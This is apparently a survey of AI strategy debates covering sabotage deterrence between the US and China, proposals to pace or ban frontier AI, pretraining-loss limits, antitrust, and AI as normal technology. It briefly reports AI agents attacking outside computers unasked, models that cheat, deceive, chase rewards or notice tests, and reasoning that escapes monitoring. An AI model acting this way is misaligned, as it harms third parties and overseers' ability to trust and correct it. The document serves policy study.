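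Under MAIM, neither side should protect its projects so heavily that sabotage would fail, because the other could take this as preparation for a bid for dominance. According to Delaney, this means that supporters of MAIM should not aim for SL5, the top of RAND's security scale, which is meant to keep out the most capable states. But if Chinese spies can enter a data centre to check on a model, they can also steal it.

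### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

MAD works by retaliation, whereas MAIM works by pre-emption, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Delaney doubt that states could retaliate reliably or tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Wildeford that a state that strikes first does not need to identify an attacker. But pre-emption demands much more of a state's spies, who have to recognise a dangerous project before it has produced anything dangerous.

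Satellites can count missile silos and find data centres, but they can't show what the chips inside a data centre are doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and buildings are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Arnold fears that Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, or might miss a real bid that relied on a new design.

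Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand them. David Abecassis calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. A state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, so it would need inspections before it could make the threat that is supposed to secure them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states won't hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason, and the danger of sabotage gives them one. That is plausible, but each side must rely on spies until inspections begin.

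The line is also harder to draw than it is for a nuclear strike, because nobody has to argue about whether a nuclear strike has happened. The line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation with no people involved. Abecassis expects developers to approach that point in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter too. American generals have never specified which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. But a foreign government has to decide to attack a power grid, whereas a company that automates a little more of its research each month may cross the line without anyone having decided to.

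**The damage from sabotage may not last.** A developer whose training run is ruined can go back to the last good copy, whereas a bombed city takes decades to rebuild. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows both countries but doesn't stop them. A developer could also spread its work across many sites or move it underground.

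Moving copies of a model to another site would help only if enough chips survived to run them. Sabotage might not need to stop a project, because a six-month delay could erase the American lead if China's own work continued. The war games suggest that China's work would not continue, because the Americans would retaliate.

Warning time matters more under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) than under mutual assured destruction (MAD). An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, but a country with submarines at sea can retaliate after it lands. A country that waits too long to sabotage a rival's AI project may not get another chance. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that AI systems would need months or years of automated research to reach superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time. Abecassis thinks it could happen too fast for rivals to notice and respond.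 Delaney adds that if the process were very slow, the leader might never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. MAIM therefore works best when AI advances slowly enough for rivals to respond but fast enough that the leader could otherwise become dominant.

### Whether fear of sabotage would start a war

Arnold describes how the threat could backfire. Each government may decide to attack first because it expects an attack if its rival suspects a breakthrough. In a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warn of attacks based on poor intelligence. They also ask why a state would back down, since stopping means losing its AI programme, while carrying on risks the same loss through sabotage but offers a chance of winning.

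This is hard to answer if the saboteur threatens only the programme. Abecassis concludes that the saboteur would have to threaten other things as well, which is much more likely to lead to war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined racer would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research and reveal its intentions. They also argue that a race creates the danger of a first strike whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Russia, for example, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. They are right that critics should compare MAIM with an unmanaged race, but a government that prepares detailed plans for sabotage will find it easier to order sabotage.

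Delaney gives rough odds for the forecast. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if America alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that its sabotage would set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would give way rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates give the forecast about a 25% chance. Lowering all three by ten points gives 15%, and raising them by ten points gives 39%. By these estimates, the standoff probably won't hold, so a country that relied on it would need another plan.

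The underlying problem is the security dilemma, long familiar in international relations, in which one side's precautions look to the other like preparation for attack. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that AI makes the dilemma worse because nobody can count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it would win a war. China might suspect a bid for dominance if the United States hardened its data centres against thieves, and the United States might suspect the same if China stockpiled chips because it feared tighter export controls.

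The three risks in their title are that a racing country could lose, start a war, or build an AI system nobody can control. They are not sure that war is likely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and an AI race would add to the existing tension over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips.

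Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy and looser controls than in the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders don't talk in public as if superintelligence were the goal. Public statements are weak evidence about a secret programme, but if Rendall and colleagues are right, American talk of a race could be self-fulfilling, as *Against Aschenbrenner* warned. They recommend that the two countries work together on AI safety research, so that whoever reaches superintelligence first is more likely to know how to control it.

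### Persuading rivals that they are safe

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a different way to avoid a war. The United States would try to convince other countries that it would never use AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. They recommend this out of American self-interest, since a war with a near-equal would do the United States enormous harm even if it won.

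Such a promise has to hold through a large change in circumstances. Penalties that look severe today might seem trivial to a country made vastly richer by AI. The president who made the promise might leave office, or find overwhelming power more tempting than expected.

Patell and Guest use a simple model to show which penalties could make a government keep its promise not to crush a rival. Suppose an aggressive government would gain *V* by crushing its rival. If it loses *m* only when it breaks the promise, then breaking it is worth *V* − *m* and keeping it is worth 0, so the government will keep its word if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If it gives up *m* in advance whatever it does, then breaking the promise is worth *V* − *m* and keeping it is worth −*m*. Because it loses *m* either way, it breaks the promise every time. Sacrifices made in advance to show goodwill therefore prove very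 little. A penalty for cheating might have to be enormous, however, because *V* could be dominance over the whole world.

Complete proof may be unnecessary, however. Suppose China thinks that losing its independence would be five times as bad as fighting a preventive war that would save it. By the model's logic, it should attack only if the chance of that loss is above 20%. Say it sees an 80% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States will get one, and a 50% chance that the Americans would then use it to crush China. The combined risk is 24%, so China attacks. If American restraint cuts the last figure to 35%, the risk falls to about 17% and China waits. These numbers are invented, but Patell and Guest argue more generally that a rival with realistic doubts needs much less reassurance than one that is certain of the worst.

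Their main mechanisms differ a lot in how easily a rival could check them:

| Mechanism | What the United States would give up | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave | Its AI systems' help in attacking other states | The published text and the behaviour of public models, but not secret versions |
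| Limits built into chips | Selected dangerous abilities | The chips, once somebody has developed the technology, which could take several years |
| Stronger war powers for Congress | The president's freedom to strike first or act covertly | The law, and whether presidents follow it in cases that become public |
| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | Exemptions from full reporting to Congress | The reporting rules, but not the weapons |
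| AI chips held in another country | Secure control of those chips, which the host could seize or destroy | The number of chips and who guards them |
| "Active shields", weapons that work only in response to an attack | The use of those weapons for a first strike | The weapons, provided inspectors could also rule out hidden ones without the limits |
| Automatic shutdown of key assets after a first strike | The assets, for example military data centres | The trigger, if neither side could fool it |

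Chips held abroad look like the most convincing of these, because the host country could act without trusting what the United States said. The United States could still use the chips remotely in the meantime. But it would have to place enough of them abroad to matter, and a country strong enough to crush China might also be strong enough to take them back.

Model specifications are much easier to adopt, but also to evade. Anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals. A rival would have to track large amounts of computing power across the whole United States to be sure that the country had no secret model without such rules.

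Laws are at least public, but their wording matters. One past bill on war powers covered combat operations "involving members of the armed forces" and lasting more than a week. It might not cover an AI-run cyberattack, which could involve no soldiers and end in an hour. Rules that bind the US government might also fail to reassure China about American companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as a sign of American state power.

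RAND researchers have also proposed making attacks less rewarding. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining restraint and reassurance with resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes making the AI industry better able to survive an attack, so that rivals have less reason to launch one. This is close to the opposite of MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. It would protect American AI, but China would need much stronger promises if it could no longer sabotage an American bid for dominance.

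### One case under both strategies

Suppose Chinese intelligence learns that an American developer has moved half its computing power to automated AI research. For a company of OpenAI's size in 2025, half would be equivalent to about 550,000 H100 chips. The buildings look the same from the outside and draw roughly the same power. The AI systems might be designing their own successors, or people might still be choosing every experiment. The research might even be on AI safety.

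Under MAIM, China should respond to this evidence by finding out whether people are still in charge, not by bombing anything. It should tell Washington privately that fully automated development would lead to sabotage, and demand an inspection. If Washington refused, China could begin with covert sabotage and escalate if the work went on. The United States should let inspectors in, keep people in control of each new model, and leave the project where it is, because moving it to a bunker would suggest to China that people were no longer in charge.

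All this could work if superintelligence were a year away. If it were only weeks away, China might have to act before it knew what the chips were doing, and would be tempted to skip the lower steps.

Restraint would have required the United States to act earlier. Before the switch, it could have told China what the research was for and placed some of the chips in a third country. China would then have had a way to respond without attacking American soil. The AI systems doing the research would have followed rules on sovereignty and refused to build any successor that lacked those rules.

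Patell and Guest trust that last safeguard least. Nobody can yet make AI systems follow such rules reliably, let alone pass them on through several generations, and rules that nobody could remove would also make it harder to correct a faulty system. The United States would therefore be least able to reassure China about automated research, which is where China would most want reassurance.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily. China could then object to anyone having half a million chips in one place, without having to guess what they were being used for. But the same rule would apply to China, so the two countries would be holding back advanced AI altogether.

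## The view that development must be slowed or stopped

People who want to hold back advanced AI disagree about how far to go. Some favour pacing, or limiting how fast AI improves so that safety work can keep up. Others want to ban superintelligence, either permanently or until someone can show that it would be safe. Executives at the leading companies now support versions of pacing. The push for a ban comes mostly from campaigners, a few researchers and some members of Congress.

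### Why Amodei decided to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The other was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked outside computers without being asked to. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

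Campaigners called for a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks this made little sense then, because nobody had a good idea of what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling powerful AI. Current models can cheat, deceive and hack, so researchers can study these faults directly. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. The extra time would also let the public decide how it wants the technology used.

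His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Frontier developers would permanently host embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access who could independently verify any promise to slow down. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law prevents such agreements. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance could be verified. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting the evaluators.

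### The proposed law

Amodei still opposes a halt. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing both infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The essay proposes five principles for legislation:

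1. Developers assess the risks of their models.
2. Models undergo testing and auditing.
3. Every frontier developer has embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people in control.
5. The law paces the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit, the most concrete of these, would require a developer to wait after finishing a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

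A 14-day wait would disrupt research far less than a 90-day wait. A chart in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on data that Anthropic released in December, shows new internal models in August, September and November, or roughly one every 45 days. At that rate, a 14-day wait would leave Anthropic's researchers using the previous model about a third of the time. With a 90-day wait, they would always be using a model at least two generations behind the newest. Even then, research would continue with the older models.

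Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. About nine such delays would add up to one of the extra years that Amodei wants. OpenAI has slowed down too, at least briefly. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes OpenAI's leaders as writing that they paused the training and evaluation of their top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI".

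### What should a limit measure?

A law that limits progress needs a way to measure it. American states have so far used training compute, and California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. But according to 机器之心, Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms now matter more than larger training runs, so a developer might stay at the frontier without passing 10^26 in a single run. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25. A fixed threshold would presumably go out of date again as algorithms improve.

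Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in November. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards it for good results on tasks such as fixing software. Pachocki would base limits partly on pretraining loss, which shows how well the model predicts text after the first stage alone:

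loss = the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

A perfect predictor would give every correct token a probability of 1, so its loss would be 0. Perplexity, the term Pachocki uses, is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so each can be calculated from the other. OpenAI measures both on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. According to The Rupture Brief, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when models began solving open mathematical problems. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose only from 37% to 47%. Small changes in loss can therefore accompany very large changes in what a model can do.

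Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would each commit not to cross a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Loss is useful for setting this limit because it sums up many abilities in one number and keeps falling after models get perfect scores on ordinary tests. Developers can also measure it before starting reinforcement learning, when they still have a chance to stop.

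Developers would reach such a limit quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. If the limit were 0.70, reaching it would have taken a year and a half at the old rate but would take two and a half months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measures loss. Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), but notes that OpenAI admits to having little test data.

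Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most basic is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the loss of older models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability:

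| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses are not comparable because each company uses its own data and units. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. The 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 was more than twice the gain from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, yet almost none of it appeared in the loss.

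All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI was improving its models mostly through reinforcement learning. Pretraining has improved a great deal since then, so a limit on loss would probably cover more of today's progress than it would have two years ago. It would still not cover gains made by other means.

**Developers could also game the measure.** Customers pay for what a finished model can do and never see its loss. A developer could therefore make the loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, for example by changing how it ends pretraining or by giving the model a slightly different objective. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives any word containing Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite,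 yet it could be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but might find it hard to tell whether a new training objective was a trick or good research. Lowering a score for general ability is harder, because the developer has to sell a worse product or lie about it.

Kaplan's third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone might make AI more dangerous. Developers would respond by putting smaller models through much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward teaches a model to chase scores. As evidence, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the second stage together. The score for bad behaviour, where lower is better, fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan acknowledges that this evidence is weak, because Fable 5.2 was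 also the model most likely to notice it was being tested. Better pretraining also carries a danger, because it lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, lists a score for the finished model's ability, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the results on models the public cannot use.

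Anthropic has no obvious selfish reason to prefer this scheme. Its best internal model scored 186.3 on the ability index, compared with 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so a limit on ability might well stop Anthropic first. However, Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public set-up, and it had no score for OpenAI's newest internal model.

Larsen and colleagues, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, support a limit on loss despite its flaws. Their main worry is an "overhang", the stock of unused progress that will build up if developers keep discovering better methods but may not train better models. Someone could steal it, or a developer could use it all at once when the limit ends. A temporary limit would still help unless the burst of progress afterwards did more harm than the extra time did good. They would prefer to restrict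 research on pretraining methods as well. They also think existing pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a limit on loss would come too late to prevent one.

### The case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and the president of MIRI, make the best-known case for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers do not choose an AI system's goals, because they adjust its weights until it behaves well in training, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. They compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar contains energy. People later invented sweeteners that contain almost none. A superintelligence might likewise end up wanting something its makers never intended. It would then take the resources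 that people need to live, and nobody could stop it. Everyone would die, so engineers could not learn from the failure as they normally do.

A 90-day wait will not satisfy someone who believes this. Amodei expects lessons from current models to make stronger ones safe, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect those lessons to fail when a system first becomes able to overpower its makers, because nobody can safely rehearse that situation. Kaplan's audit results would support Amodei's view if they still held for models that could not tell they were being tested. At present, a model learning to behave well and one learning to recognise tests could get much the same scores.

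Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei merely asserts that careful work can make the risks very small. Pacing could also do more than delay development. Amodei proposed in June that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. If officials used that power strictly, and nobody could show that superintelligence was safe, the result would be close to a ban.

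The campaign group ControlAI wants a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by Leahy and Alfour, distinguishes superintelligence, defined as AI powerful enough to outcompete humanity, from its "precursors", the chips, techniques and other resources needed to build it. The paper argues that every country should ban superintelligence immediately, even if others don't, because a system that nobody can control would first threaten the country that built it. Precursors have military, scientific and commercial uses, so the paper proposes an international agreement to monitor and regulate them, under which no country would have to give them up alone.

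For the same reason, Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new American data centres. Developers could move abroad, use the data centres they already have, or find better algorithms. Training a model as good as GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 originally and costs about $73 today, nearly 600 times less.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further within the United States. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed precursor traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objects that the bill would criminalise AI already in use. Any ban on precursors has this problem, because the abilities that make a system good at programming also make it good at AI research. In November, Casar called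 a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. This resembles Amodei's speed limit, although Amodei would let AI-assisted research continue after a wait.

### Would rivals slow down too?

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but the American lead over China may be only several months, so American developers who slowed down alone for that long might lose their lead entirely. A six-week delay would be much less risky. Amodei therefore wants to keep export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz agrees that America's advantages leave room for reasonable precautions.

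If the leader slowed down, Chinese developers might slow down too, because they would have fewer advances to copy. But nobody knows how much they depend on copying, so a long slowdown without China would be risky.

ControlAI's solution is a treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have joined. Until then no country gives anything up, so none has to trust others to follow its example. But the treaty would slow nothing while governments negotiated, which could take years. Once it was in force, members would punish violations with export controls, tariffs, sanctions and trade embargoes. Leahy and Alfour also say countries have a legitimate right to defend themselves against a state that pursues superintelligence. The treaty would therefore rely, as a last resort, on threats much like those in MAIM, and a government might likewise act on bad intelligence.

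Aschenbrenner thinks any state would be tempted to cheat on an agreement to slow or stop development because the cheater would win. The best reply from supporters of such an agreement is that if nobody can control superintelligence, a state that cheated would be building something that would destroy it, so its leaders would want to stop for their own sake. This reply works only if leaders believe that nobody can control superintelligence. A government that trusted its engineers to keep control would still be tempted to cheat, and it might also wrongly believe that its rivals could keep control.

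### Could anyone check?

The measures that companies propose are easiest for the companies themselves to verify. OpenAI and Anthropic each calculate loss on private code, and OpenAI's essays name no outside body to check the figures. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for all developers. Auditors would also have to read the training methods and data, and try to bring out any abilities that a company had hidden. Compliance with a waiting period is even harder to observe from outside, because a model uses the same chips for forbidden research as for permitted work.

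Embedded evaluators with enough access could check whether an American company was complying with a speed limit. Applying the limit to China would require similar access to Chinese companies, and presumably Chinese access to American ones. Neither country seems likely to agree to that soon, so a worldwide limit is much less practical than a domestic one.

A ban could rely more on counting chips. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in 2025, so inspectors could easily find a project of today's size. Small projects would be harder to find, and better algorithms would make them more dangerous every year. Leahy and Alfour use the falling cost of GPT-2 to show that a ban on new data centres would fail, but the same trend means that any treaty regulating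 data centres above a certain size would have to keep lowering its threshold.

One response is to restrict research itself. Yudkowsky and Soares would outlaw publishing more efficient AI methods. This would severely limit scientific freedom, and a government could still do the research in secret, though it would work more slowly if it had few chips for experiments. A treaty could therefore make cheating slower and harder even if it could not prevent it, but nobody knows how much time that would gain.

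### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers. A joint promise to improve AI more slowly could look like such an agreement, even if everyone made it for safety reasons. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. According to the Associated Press, he asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to let developers discuss safety, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work need not wait for one.

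On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. The suit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to keep them from talking to one another, though it does not show that the companies broke the law. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on whether to change the rules. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

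Developers can reduce the legal risk by acting separately. Under Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, each developer would adopt the common limits individually. Anthropic likewise chose its own 14-day wait. But on November 30 Amodei announced Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's leaders disclosed their September pause. A court would need evidence about the companies' private conversations to tell whether they were responding to the same dangers or signalling to each other.

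Legislation would solve most of this problem, since companies would not need to agree with one another to slow down if the law required it. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle mainly to voluntary slowdowns, and it gives little reason to reject a ban or a mandatory limit on the pace of development.

### Who gains from slowing down

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because they would make rivals adopt tests and audits that it already uses. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can restrain a company without government force behind them. Amodei models these evaluators on bank supervisors, but the law requires banks to have supervisors.

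Whether pacing preserves the leader's position depends on what the law limits. A limit on how fast each developer may improve keeps the leader ahead, whereas rivals can catch up under a fixed ceiling. A ceiling just above Anthropic's score of 186.3 would leave Anthropic almost no room to improve, while a company at 176 could still gain ten points. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would also slow the leader most. Compulsory audits are more likely to help large companies, because a small competitor has to spread the cost over fewer customers.

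Anthropic's restraint has not obviously hurt it. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay and the 14-day wait. Investors may have expected fewer accidents or friendlier regulators, but they evidently did not expect a great loss of business. If slowing down costs a company little money, other companies will be easier to persuade, but Anthropic's restraint is then weaker evidence of how it would behave if slowing down were expensive.

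Some of Amodei's proposals, however, could cost his company a lot. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect developers from being sued for harm they cause through carelessness. That answers part of Karpf's complaint, since companies seeking to write their own rules usually want protection from both stricter state laws and lawsuits. Whether the rest of the complaint is answered depends on Congress. Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans. The Democrats, whose leaders have called for an AI bill, will control both houses from January, but the White House may not welcome any bill they pass.

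## The view that change will be gradual and access should be wide

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the assumption behind proposals to slow AI down, that progress inside a few companies will soon change everyone else's life. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Amadori and colleagues class such views as the "replacement doctrine", the view that AI will take over many human tasks without letting one state defeat all others or causing human extinction.

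Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving, so a laboratory breakthrough would not refute their view. They reject the usual comparison between an AI system and an unaided person, because people have always gained power by using tools and will use AI too. They think the fair comparison is between AI and people working with AI. Chess is an exception, because even a grandmaster can add almost nothing to a chess program, but Narayanan and Kapoor think few real jobs depend so heavily on fast calculation.

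### Why adoption takes longer than invention

The argument distinguishes invention, innovation and adoption, which people often conflate. Invention produces a new AI method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use the product. The product's spread through society, called diffusion, may require new laws, habits and forms of organisation.

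Narayanan expects adaptation, the stage in which organizations change how they work to make use of AI, to take decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at a machine learning conference in Seoul, he says it has hardly begun, even in software. Suppose a developer trains a model that can read contracts, another company builds it into a tool that checks them against a client's policies, and some law firms buy the tool. Their lawyers still have to learn when to trust it. Adaptation comes last, when the firms may change how they charge, how they train junior lawyers and who answers for a mistake.

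Electricity followed this pattern. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric ones, left everything else in place and saved little. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, once owners realised they could send power wherever they needed it, rebuilt their factories around production lines, and changed how they hired and trained workers.

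Better AI would not remove every cause of delay, partly because hospitals and other organisations cannot safely learn by making mistakes. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it had partly learned to predict what doctors already knew. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve because each round of learning had to be safe enough for real roads, whereas AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, could learn from millions of harmless games in a few hours.

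Poor reliability is another cause of gradual change. An AI system that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a firm could give it only those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably on any task, which would make it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's team found that standard tests did not distinguish between the two. When the team measured reliability separately, it found an increase of only five or ten percentage points over about two years, while accuracy rose sharply.

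Figures on use can mislead for similar reasons. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that this includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. These figures are dated, and use has certainly grown since.

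Critics question whether electricity is a good comparison for AI. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier inventions. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that AI will spread slowly and that people can control advanced AI without first aligning it. An AI system could at least draw up plans for redesigning a factory around itself and train the staff, which an electric motor could not do. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that many delays have little to do with a shortage of intelligence. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology that is widely known to be out of date.

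### Resilience instead of emergency powers

If harm comes mostly from how people use AI, a government can act at many points besides the developer to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want it to concentrate on resilience, which *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines as the capacity to adapt. A model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, but email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Screening orders for synthetic DNA likewise helps protect against biological attacks, whether or not the attackers use AI.

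The main alternative is nonproliferation, which limits how many people can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models. It worked moderately well for nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no comparable bottleneck, so governments would have to keep tightening the rules as training became cheaper. If someone then stole a model or found a much cheaper way to train one, a society that had relied on the rules would have few other defences.

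The journalist Derek Thompson agreed with much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economics but not with their view of the dangers. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asked whether AI is normal at all and concluded that its unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in a second essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who did not cause them, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

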